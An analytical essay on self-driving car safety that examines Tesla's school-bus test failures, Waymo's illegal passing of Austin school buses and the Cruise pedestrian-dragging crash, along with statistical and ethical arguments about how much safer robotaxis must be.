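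Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025) describes a test in which a Tesla approached a school bus a few hundred yards ahead in the other lane. As the car accelerated towards 25 miles per hour, the bus driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended the stop arm, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin in the car's path. The car drove past the bus and hit the mannequin. The volunteers repeated the test seven times in case the result was a fluke, and the car hit the mannequin each time. According to a press release from The Dawn Project (2025), the software was version 13.2.9, then the latest, and it never disengaged or alerted the car's driver to a collision.

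The reasoning behind the rule of three also works for failures. If the software fails this test with probability p, eight independent runs all fail with probability p^8, and setting that at 5 percent gives the lowest plausible p:

p^8 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69.

The tests therefore support a failure probability of at least 69 percent in those conditions, at 95 percent confidence. One failure in one run would have supported a lower bound of only 5 percent, while 59 failures in a row would have supported 95 percent. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reported six runs instead of eight, all of them failures. The discrepancy hardly matters, because six failures in six runs would still support a lower bound of 61 percent.

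The words "in those conditions" matter much more. All the runs took place on one street, on one morning, with one car and one bus. If something about that street caused the failure, it could have done so in every run, and another fifty runs there would have raised the 69 percent without showing what happens on other streets. Eight runs on eight streets, with different buses, would have supported a much broader claim for little extra effort.

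It is also unclear how far the result applied to Tesla's robotaxis, which were due to start ten days later. NewsNation reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said they would use different software. But Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, reports Musk saying that the software was the same as in any new Model Y. If the two versions differed, somebody would have had to repeat the test on a robotaxi to learn whether it failed in the same way.

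### Which objections touch the finding

In the test, the car did not stop for a stopped school bus, and it hit a child-sized figure next to one. Most of the objections concern only the figure.

CleanTechnica (2025) describes the figure dashing out from behind a parked car and the Tesla braking too late. A driver who obeyed the law would already have stopped for the bus. Driving even 200 yards at 25 miles per hour takes 16 seconds, ample time to notice a yellow bus with flashing lights. Commenters quoted by Dnistran argued that no human driver could have stopped in time, and they may be right about a driver who hadn't stopped for the bus. At 20 miles per hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react needs about 60 feet to stop, so a figure that appeared closer than that would probably have been hit.

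The complaint that the scene was staged is similarly limited, because the bus and its lights were real. Some commenters suggested that the software could tell a dummy from a child, and one posted a video of a Tesla stopping for a real child. That is a reason for caution about the mannequin.

The tester's motives are a fair concern. Dan O'Dowd, who founded the Dawn Project, is also chief executive of Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers and which Engadget describes as a competitor in automated driving. The Dawn Project wants regulators to ban Tesla's software and the public to boycott the company. A tester with these motives might misreport the runs, although that is harder in front of journalists. He might also pick a scene he expects the car to fail, and O'Dowd almost certainly did, since he told Streetsblog USA that he had run dozens of similar tests in other states.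 That choice doesn't weaken the 69 percent figure, which applies only to that scene, but it means the eight runs shouldn't be treated as a sample of how Teslas usually drive.

The press accounts also conflict on details. In one, the car was travelling at "full speed", while in another it was going around 20 miles per hour and braked and stopped after the impact. One outlet described the mannequin as inflatable and another as cardboard. The accounts agree about the bus and the collisions, but data from the car would have been better evidence.

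Tesla sells the system as "Supervised", and Carscoops points out that it is meant for a "fully attentive driver". Maltin deliberately did not intervene. Supervision reduces the risk to children, because an attentive driver would usually brake, but it does not change what the software did, and a car running the same software with no driver would lack that protection. The Dawn Project cites a case from March 2023 in which a self-driving Tesla passed a stopped school bus in North Carolina and struck a child, breaking the child's neck and leg. If that account is right, supervision failed there, though one case cannot show how often it fails.

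The dispute over the Dawn Project's tests is potentially the most damaging. In June 2022, the group drove a Model 3 into a child-sized mannequin on a Californian racetrack at 24, 27 and 25 miles per hour. In Askew (2022), *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests*, Fred Lambert of Electrek points out that the car's screen did not show the blue line that appears when Full Self-Driving is active. He suspected that the software would not engage on a closed course because it relied on map data. The driver signed an affidavit that he had switched the software on, and the group released more footage in which it seemed to be active. According to Lambert, warnings shown in that footage appear only below 20 miles per hour.

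If the software was off, the 2022 test proved nothing about it. That doubt is much weaker for the 2025 test, in which the car followed a programmed route on public streets and continued along it after hitting the mannequin, without anyone touching the pedals. The earlier dispute is still a good reason to ask for a continuous recording of the screen and the car's log.

### From a defect to a rate of harm

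Suppose that everyone accepts the finding. To work out how many people the defect will hurt, we need two more numbers:

harm per mile = how often the situation arises × chance of failure in it × chance that a failure injures someone.

The Dawn Project's test gives a lower bound on the chance of failure in one setting. It gives no estimate of exposure. It also gives only a rough indication of the chance of injury, because Maltin did not intervene.

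Take the invented fleet from the opening example, which met a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and injured a child in one failure out of 1,000, but suppose that it now fails to stop for only one bus in 100:

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The defect injures one child per billion miles. Over 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026, this fleet would encounter about 27,000 stopped buses and illegally pass 271 of them. The expected number of injuries would be 0.27, with a 76 percent chance of none. A critic could therefore show a real video of a different violation every day for nine months while the company truthfully reported that nobody had been hurt.

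The fleet's average crash rate would not reveal the defect either. Waymo's cars have about 670 injury crashes per billion miles, so one more per billion miles would raise the rate by 0.15 percent. Even if the rate without the defect were known exactly, detecting a change that small would take about 2.6 trillion miles, close to what all American drivers cover in a year.

The result depends heavily on each number. If the cars failed at 69 percent of stopped buses, the defect would injure 69 children per billion miles. If they also met a bus only once in a million miles, the figure would fall back below one. A critic therefore needs to know more than the chance of failure to tell whether the defect is a serious public danger, and the company's average alone doesn't show that the defect is harmless.

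There is some evidence on how dangerous it is when human drivers pass stopped school buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes NHTSA's count of 36 children whom other vehicles struck and killed near school buses from 2014 to 2023. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* gives a national estimate of 43.5 million illegal passes a year, based on a one-day count by bus drivers in 36 states and Washington, D.C. If that number held throughout the decade, roughly one illegal pass in 12 million killed a child. Injuries must be more common, but 1 in 1,000 could easily be too high for human drivers.

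Software that passes a stopped school bus may be more or less dangerous than a person who does the same. Many people who pass a stopped bus know it is there and can watch for children. A self-driving car that fails to recognise the bus may have no reason to slow down, but it can still be good at detecting children, in which case the violation is less dangerous than it looks.

### Waymo and the school buses

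In June 2025, O'Dowd told Streetsblog USA that Waymo's cars had not had this kind of trouble with school buses. Three months later, an Atlanta television station showed one driving around a stopped bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing arm extended, according to NHTSA's description, quoted by MPR News (2025). Waymo said that the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If this had been the only incident, it might have remained a dispute about one driveway.

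The news from Atlanta prompted Austin's school district to check its own video. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin, in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo. But the cameras on all 519 of its buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymos between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations.

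In the videos, some cars drove past the first stop arm and halted beside the bus before passing the second. Others stopped and then went around the bus. Six of the videos that the local station KXAN reviewed showed children. In one, the car waited while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road.

Unlike the Tesla test's eight failures in eight runs, the Waymo failures do not give a failure probability, because nobody counted the buses for which Waymo's cars stopped correctly. But they are stronger evidence than the Tesla test that the problem was not limited to one staged encounter, because they happened on different streets and days, in ordinary traffic, with no campaigner choosing the scene.

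On November 5, Waymo wrote to the district that it had made software updates. Five more violations followed that month, and on November 20 the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo declined. It said the updates had not reached the whole fleet until November 17, so the violations before that date are weak evidence against the completed fix.

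The later violations are harder to explain. By December 5 the district had a twentieth case, and FOX 7 Austin lists further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. On December 10, Waymo filed a recall of all 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. They all shared the fault, whether or not anyone had caught them passing a bus. The recall did not take the cars out of service. Its remedy was the software that Waymo said it had finished installing in November.

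In its recall notice, Waymo attributed the problem to cars that yielded to a bus, then drove on after determining that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that many of the cars on video never visibly stopped or slowed. KXAN's descriptions support him in at least some cases. If Waymo's explanation covers only part of the behaviour, a repair based on it may fix only that part.

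Koopman also counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes. That may be double counting, if the recall was only the formal record of the November update. But he is right that the episode is evidence about Waymo's testing as well as about how its cars behave around school buses. Either the fault was old and Waymo had missed it or left it alone, or it was new and the pre-release checks missed it. In both cases, there is less reason to believe Waymo when it says the next fault is fixed.

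In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, but more violations followed. Such tests can miss a rare fault. A car that fails once in 100 encounters has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that may have triggered the fault.

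By February 10, 2026, the district's total had reached 25 violations, six of them after the November update. The count covers about 60 school days before the update and about 45 after it. If the violation rate had not changed, the chance of six or fewer of the 25 falling after the update would be about 5 percent. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" is therefore plausible, but the update did not end the problem.

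The NTSB opened its own investigation in January. Its account of the January 12 case, in which a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, complicates the idea of a single defect. The NTSB found that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. If the same scene were set up again and another worker gave the right answer, the car might stop properly. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

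Waymo's main defence was its record of injuring far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. That record is irrelevant to how often the cars fail to stop for a bus, but it is relevant to how often such a failure injures someone. Waymo also said that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars had proceeded cautiously with nobody in their path. A car that reliably detects children is less dangerous beside a school bus than one that does not, even if both break the law. But the record comes mostly from ordinary streets, where children do not suddenly appear from in front of a bus, expecting traffic to stop for its lights.

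On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its earlier investigation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents came after the remedy, but the software may still have improved, because the period after the remedy was probably much longer and Waymo was driving more miles. Outsiders can't check this because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the repair failed, and there are no reports of a child being injured in these incidents.

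### How often people pass the same buses

Waymo told Reuters that its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", while critics say it is far worse. Both comparisons depend on the denominator used to calculate the rates.

School Transportation News compares violations per vehicle. Between mid-August and February 10, about 8,000 drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses, or one for every 263 of the 2.1 million vehicles in the greater Austin area. Waymo had 25 violations with just over 100 cars, or about one for every four cars, which is 65 times the rate for human drivers. Koopman uses a Waymo fleet of 200 and a smaller area, and calculates that 12 percent of Waymo's cars committed violations, compared with about 1 percent of human drivers. In a follow-up, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman puts the difference at "perhaps 10x".

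But a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. Waymo's fleet covers about 17 million miles a month. If it has about 3,000 vehicles, the number in the recall, each drives more than 5,000 miles a month, perhaps five times as much as a private car. Dividing by five reduces the 65-fold difference to 13-fold, and Koopman's 12-fold difference to a little over twofold.

Even the corrected figures are rough. Many cars in greater Austin never go near this district's buses, which makes human drivers look too good. But robotaxis run at night, when there are no school buses, while many people commute just as children are being picked up. That makes Waymo look better per mile than it would per bus encountered.

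Waymo looks better, by contrast, against the national estimate of 43.5 million illegal passes over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one per 74,000 miles. Its 25 violations in perhaps three to six million Austin miles come to one per 120,000 to 240,000 miles. But the national estimate comes from bus drivers who counted every illegal pass they saw, while Austin's figure includes only violations that police confirmed on one district's video. The two rates are therefore not comparable, and a company could make itself look good by choosing the national rate as its benchmark.

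Critics have also made too much of repeat offences. Austin's school police say that about 98 percent of the drivers they ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, and Koopman concludes that people are "more trainable" than a robotaxi. But he estimates that only about 1 percent of drivers got a ticket at all, so nearly all of those ticketed would have avoided a second one even if they had learned nothing. Waymo's software also had far more chances to reoffend, because it was driving at least half a million miles a month in Austin, while an ordinary driver covers about 1,000.

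Waymo and human drivers should be compared by violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Cameras on the buses already catch the vehicles that pass, and the district could also count the vehicles that stop at a sample of bus stops. Until somebody does, the evidence doesn't support Waymo's claim to be better than people, or any precise figure for how much worse it is.

### What makes a failure report strong

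A tester should disclose enough for a stranger to repeat the test. The Dawn Project disclosed the place, the date and the software version, but a fuller report would also include the car's log, its exact speed, and how far away it was when the bus lights came on and when the mannequin appeared. Because those distances were missing, people could argue over whether a human driver would have stopped.

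Repeat runs are most useful when the tester fixes their number in advance, reports all of them and changes one condition at a time. Running the Tesla test without a mannequin would isolate the failure to stop for the bus, and running it without a bus would show whether the car detects a small figure in time. The test also lacked a comparison with a human driver, which could be made on a closed track without warning the driver about the mannequin.

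Independent replication is the best answer to doubts about a campaigner's motives. Replicating the Tesla test takes a car, a rented bus and a day's work by someone with no stake in the result. The Waymo fault is harder to replicate because it is intermittent and an outsider cannot borrow a robotaxi and its remote staff. Twenty clean attempts would rule out only failure rates above 14 percent, so a company does not refute a report of a rare fault by failing to reproduce it.

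Finally, the report needs an estimate of how often the cars meet stopped buses. A campaigner can make a rough one from bus timetables and traffic counts, but the company should be able to make a much better one from its logs. If Waymo's cars met a stopped bus every 10,000 miles, they would meet about 1,700 in a school month. By the rule of three, one month without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about one in 570. Waymo could publish how many stopped buses its cars have met since November 2025 and how many they passed. Those counts would be far more informative than the absence of citations.

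## Whether a lower average is safe enough

Suppose that somebody has made those counts and that both sides accept all the evidence. The fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would, and its cars still drive past some stopped school buses. The fleet's defenders can then argue that the failure is a price worth paying. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The fleet causes less harm in total than the drivers it replaces.
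2. No victim counts for more than any other.
3. The only options are to run the fleet with its failure or to go back to human drivers.
4. Regulators should choose the option that causes less harm in total.

Anyone who accepts all four has to let the fleet run.

The claim about total harm can be true even if the driving software makes things worse. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary cars because its automatic emergency brakes more than make up for the danger its driving software adds. They call this a risk subsidy, and cite researcher Noah Goodall's analysis of one real automation feature. Early users crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with the feature on than with it off, though still less often than the average American car. In such a case, a regulator could prevent more harm by keeping the brakes and banning the software.

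Total injuries can also rise even if the injury rate per mile falls. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that cheap robotaxis may increase the distance people travel and draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer than driving. If a fleet halved the injury rate per mile but tripled the miles travelled, injuries would rise by 50%.

The premise about the options is the easiest to attack, because a company can usually repair a fault. If Waymo can make its cars stop for school buses without losing the rest of its safety advantage, the violations aren't necessary for that advantage. The argument then justifies running the cars while engineers work on the repair, but not leaving the fault in place. A regulator can also restrict a fleet instead of stopping it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads for about eight hours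 of each school day, which would have avoided most of the buses but also given up part of the safety benefit. Getting the benefit requires accepting the failure only if no reasonable repair or restriction would remove it.

A company applying for its first permit cannot point to a lower average, since it has no record yet. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) would let such a company start on a reasonable expectation of safety if it monitors its cars and fixes the causes of near misses without waiting for crashes. Under those conditions, the company must fix a reproducible failure even if its average is good.

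The principle that no victim counts for more than another is hard to deny, but it does not by itself establish that regulators should look only at the total number of victims. People can value every life equally and still object to how a policy distributes the danger.

### The other conditions

Koopman and Widen want a fleet to meet six conditions, one of which is about net risk. The other five concern who bears the risk, how carefully the cars drive, whether harm clusters around one hazard, whether the company follows engineering standards, and whether it treats people fairly.

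A lower average can still leave some people at greater risk. Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may reject it even though it saves 900 lives overall. A European Commission ethics report recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) cite the real case of the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district of San Francisco that accounted for 11 of the fire department's 74 reports of robotaxi incidents. They also note that the Tenderloin is one of the country's busiest places for emergency calls. Without the number of calls in each district, the 11 reports do not show that robotaxis were a greater hazard there.

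The condition on careful driving rules out nearly all behaviour that would count as negligence in a person. Tesla, for example, had to recall software it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that a good record does not excuse a bad act, since saving a thousand lives does not entitle someone to kill one person. That is right about blame, but a licensing decision is about the future, so a regulator can't ignore the lives saved.

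American regulators already look for concentrated hazards. NHTSA opened an investigation into one driving-automation system after a pattern of collisions with emergency vehicles, which eventually included at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. It did not ask whether the system was safer overall than human drivers. But looking only for specific defects can miss a high overall crash rate. Koopman observes that a car that crashes more than any other model escapes recall if nobody can identify a particular defect. He imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads could become much more dangerous, yet the cars would have no defect to recall. A regulator therefore needs to test for both concentrated hazards and overall safety.

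The case for engineering standards is clearest before a fleet has a safety record. In 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software was designed on the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks, and the car's own emergency braking was off. The industry then revised its standard for road tests, but in 2024 Koopman and Widen knew of no operating company that publicly claimed to follow it. Once a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles, its compliance with standards adds little to what regulators know about common crashes, but it is still evidence about rare ones and about the next software release.

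The Tempe crash also illustrates the condition on fairness. The test driver received probation after a plea deal, while Uber faced no criminal charge, even though the NTSB found serious faults in the company's safety culture. Koopman and Widen borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine in this way. Such unfair blame is a good reason to change who is held responsible for a crash, but a weaker reason to keep a safe fleet off the road.

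Much of their case is a prediction about what the public will accept, and people can be wrong about what to accept. Koopman also sets a separate threshold for each condition, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another. He argues that a weighted score would let one group's safety concerns override another's. But failing a single condition could then keep a life-saving fleet off the road. The condition against shifting risk is especially sensitive to how groups are defined, because if the population is divided finely enough, some group will do worse. Koopman limits the condition to a "substantive" increase for an "identifiable" group, which helps, but somebody still has to decide what those words mean.

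### Deaths that no human driver would cause

Koopman uses an extreme example to separate the number of deaths from how they happen. Suppose robotaxis were 1,000 times safer than human drivers and cut deaths on American roads from 40,000 a year to 40, but all 40 were horrific and would look like deliberate killing if a person had been driving. Koopman grants that so large a benefit might still justify the robotaxis.

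A lower average would surely be safe enough if the 40 deaths could happen to anyone. In a population of about 340 million, each person's yearly risk would fall from 1 in 8,500 to 1 in 8.5 million. The strangeness of the deaths would be a good reason to look for a fault, but hardly a reason to prefer the old risk.

Koopman also describes a variation on the fleet that kills only children at school buses, and it is harder to accept. Deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. The United States has roughly 50 million schoolchildren, so each would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000, higher than the average American's risk of dying in a crash today. Almost everyone else would gain at the children's expense. This concentration of risk is a much better objection to the fleet than the strangeness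 of its crashes.

### The Cruise crash

A real failure of this kind happened in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street against the signal, knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

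While the woman walked through its lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. Its camera captured the Nissan hitting her in the next lane, but the robotaxi did not slow down. She entered its lane again 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have prevented this second collision, but the software sent the braking command half a second later, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over because the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour and stopped only because her legs had made a wheel slip. She survived with severe injuries.

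Koopman compares five of the robotaxi's mistakes with what a person might have done. The Nissan's driver had also accelerated towards the woman. An inattentive driver might have missed the collision in the next lane, and even an alert one could not have braked quickly enough once she reappeared. Neither the car nor its support team seems to have called the emergency services, but a driver in shock might also have left that to a passer-by. But no reasonable driver would have driven on with the woman under the car. Exponent accepted that an alert person would have known about the impact and investigated before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation. Remote workers connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

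In a crash rate, the Cruise collision counts as one injury crash, the same as if the car had not dragged the victim. Cruise's chief executive nevertheless cited the company's overall safety record as a reason to keep the fleet running, and called the collision an extremely rare "edge case".

By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise tried to play regulators a video that included it, but connection problems interfered in most of the meetings, and its staff did not mention the dragging to NHTSA or the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Journalists saw a version of the video without the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: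 the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and the company had misrepresented safety information.

The suspension is therefore poor evidence that one failure can outweigh a good average. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. But the DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, which suggests that the driverless cars' behaviour mattered too. Nobody can tell from the decision whether a company that had been candid about the same crash would have kept its permits.

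Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another California regulator, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission deserves more weight than an internal review that included no interviews with regulators. It also weakens any statistic that depends on Cruise's own accounts of its crashes, because a regulator who finds one serious omission has reason to doubt the other reports.

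### Whether a person put at risk has a complaint

Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to poorer people on foot. Human drivers killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022, and tripling that number gives about 22,600. If nobody else died on the roads, total deaths would fall by more than 17,000 a year even though about 15,000 more pedestrians would be killed. Would pedestrians have a valid complaint despite the passengers' gains?

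The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (not the Waymo researcher of that surname) gives one reason to doubt that a lower average is safe enough. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that a principle must be justifiable to each person separately. In his example, a technician at a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. The robotaxi case is harder because a passenger who would die if robotaxis were banned has as serious a complaint as a pedestrian who would die if they were allowed.

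In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. An exchange of risk between drivers and pedestrians can often meet this test, because most people are both. Under Koopman's imagined fleet, the yearly risk for someone who rides and walks about as much as the average American would fall from 1 in 8,500 to about 1 in 15,000. Someone who only walks would bear the extra risk without the protection, and could fairly object.

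Johann Frick reaches a similar result in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), where he defends judging a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who the victims will be. A policy can then be justifiable to everyone even if it is certain to kill somebody. On this view, the fleet that causes 40 bizarre deaths is easy to defend because it improves everyone's prospects, but the fleet that kills schoolchildren is not, because it foreseeably worsens the children's prospects.

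Other philosophers think the total should decide. The economist John Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if they were equally likely to be anyone in society. Such a person would accept the tripled risk to pedestrians, because their own overall chance of dying would be lower. Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), argues that most people already accept such trades for much smaller benefits when they support speed limits that save time but lead to some deaths. Today's risks are also a questionable baseline. Human drivers impose them, and nobody designed their distribution to be fair, so it is unclear why pedestrians should have a special claim to the present level.

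These replies show that the pedestrians' complaint does not automatically rule out the cars. But Harsanyi's argument leaves out what pedestrians know about their position. It also does not justify a company's choice not to slow its cars near pedestrians when it could. The complaint is therefore most serious when an identifiable group bears the extra risk, gets little of the benefit, and could easily be protected.

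Waymo's school-bus violations meet only part of that description. The company's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than the benchmark predicts, so children on foot may well be safer overall with Waymo's cars around, even if the cars handle stopped school buses worse than human drivers do. Waymo's published totals cannot confirm this because they do not separate children from adults. If children are safer overall, their parents' strongest complaint is about the delay in fixing a known fault.

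### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be much safer than human-driven ones. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, which Koopman and Widen cite, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some people judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. For self-driving cars to be broadly acceptable, traffic risk had to be about a hundred times lower than it is now.

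Waymo's record falls between the two figures. Its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as its own benchmark for injury crashes and about 19 times as safe for serious-injury crashes.

There are reasons to discount the higher demand. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in a 2021 paper also called *How safe is safe enough?*, trace extreme demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, which leads them to want a car that beats their own imagined record. Survey respondents also give up nothing by asking for a hundredfold improvement. The surveys help predict how people will react to robotaxis, but they can't establish what level of risk is justified.

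### Ten times safer, and never worse

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an organisation founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed a rule that requires a large average improvement and protects against shifted risk. Its framework, *Safety First, Always*, calls this the "Gain & Guard Rule". Before full commercial deployment, a company must show at least a tenfold reduction in fatality, injury and crash rates, averaged over all the operating domains where it has permission to drive, and must not increase those rates in any single domain. Koopman contributed to the 75-page framework, according to Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026).

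The group's policy counsel, Marco Conner, defends the high standard in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026). He compares judging robotaxis against human drivers to judging a new seat belt against having no seat belt. The analogy shows why matching human drivers is too low a goal, but not why the minimum should be ten times safer rather than three. Conner wants the standard to rise eventually to 100 times safer, closer to the record of commercial aviation.

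Companies would advance through five stages, from simulation to full deployment, with regulators deciding when they could move on. Andrew Miller, who writes Changing Lanes and contributed to the framework, says its example thresholds for the supervised stages are two and four times safer than human drivers. These stages would let a newer company collect miles and prevent some injuries before it reached the full standard. They would also reduce, but not eliminate, the deaths that result from setting a high standard.

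Waymo does not yet meet the tenfold requirement as the rule is worded, although Miller believes it does. Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes is well above tenfold, but its reduction in all injury crashes is less than sixfold. Teoh and colleagues found only about a threefold reduction in crashes that people would probably report to the police.

A tenfold reduction is harder to show for deaths. At the 2024 American death rate, the rule of three requires 2.5 billion miles without a death, which would take Waymo about 12 years at its present pace. A fleet exactly ten times safer than human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death. Regulators would have to accept injury data instead, or let companies reach a very large scale before the "full" deployment that the safety rule is supposed to control.

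### Too few crashes in each domain

Changing Lanes identifies a more basic problem with the requirement never to be worse. Dividing a fleet's record into domains leaves few events in each. Suppose a regulator defines 40 domains, such as one district in rain at night, and a company drives 2 million miles in each. Over that distance, at Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes in each domain, but only 0.4 crashes with serious injury or worse. At the national rate, they would cause 0.024 deaths.

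A single death in one of those domains would put the fleet's death rate there at about 40 times the human rate. Yet even if the fleet were ten times safer than human drivers in every domain, it would have a 9 percent chance of at least one death across the 40 domains. A regulator who withdrew the fleet after that death could easily be reacting to bad luck.

Injury crashes are common enough to be useful, but the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fleet is no worse than human drivers in each domain, it can have at most two injury crashes in any domain. A fleet with Waymo's 82 percent advantage everywhere would have an 84 percent chance of passing in any one domain, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing in all 40. If the regulator must instead show that the fleet is worse, a safe fleet will usually keep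 its permission in any given domain, but the regulator will miss about a quarter of the domains in which the fleet is twice as dangerous as human drivers.

Miller proposes judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations rather than relying on deaths. He also wants states to agree in advance on a list of domains and on how much driving each needs before its results count. This would prevent companies from defining domains to fit their good results and critics from defining one around a single crash.

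Violations are especially useful because they are much more common than injuries. If a car fleet encounters one stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, as before, it encounters 200 in 2 million miles. If human drivers illegally pass one bus in 100 and the fleet passes one in 20, human drivers would average two violations in 200 encounters and the fleet would average ten. Human drivers would have ten or more by chance only about once in 20,000 sets of 200 encounters, so ten violations by the fleet would give the regulator strong evidence of a problem.

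The framework's "Lawful AV" rules already provide for such counts. A fleet that kept breaking traffic laws would face a review, then suspension and then revocation, even if nobody got hurt. As with Austin's school buses, regulators would need rates per encounter for both the fleet and human drivers, because a fixed limit would penalise a fleet for being large. Koopman acknowledges that it is hard to decide how something like licence points should work when thousands of cars have the same driver.

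Violation counts would also miss some dangerous faults. Before the crash in October 2023, Cruise's cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire truck. Rules like these might have restricted the fleet earlier, but those incidents did not indicate that a car would drive off with a person underneath it. The framework therefore also lets regulators step in after specific serious incidents without waiting for a pattern, Streetsblog USA reports.

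## Precaution and the cost of waiting

A regulator who restricts a fleet after one serious incident, before anyone knows whether it is part of a pattern, is taking a precaution. The usual justification is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. The principle has a weaker and a stronger form, and only the stronger one determines who must prove safety.

The weaker form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Applied to traffic, this would let Austin take a cheap step to protect children at bus stops without first proving that a Waymo would hit a child. But it would not put the burden of proof on Waymo, and the city might still have to show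 that the threat was serious and the step was worth its cost.

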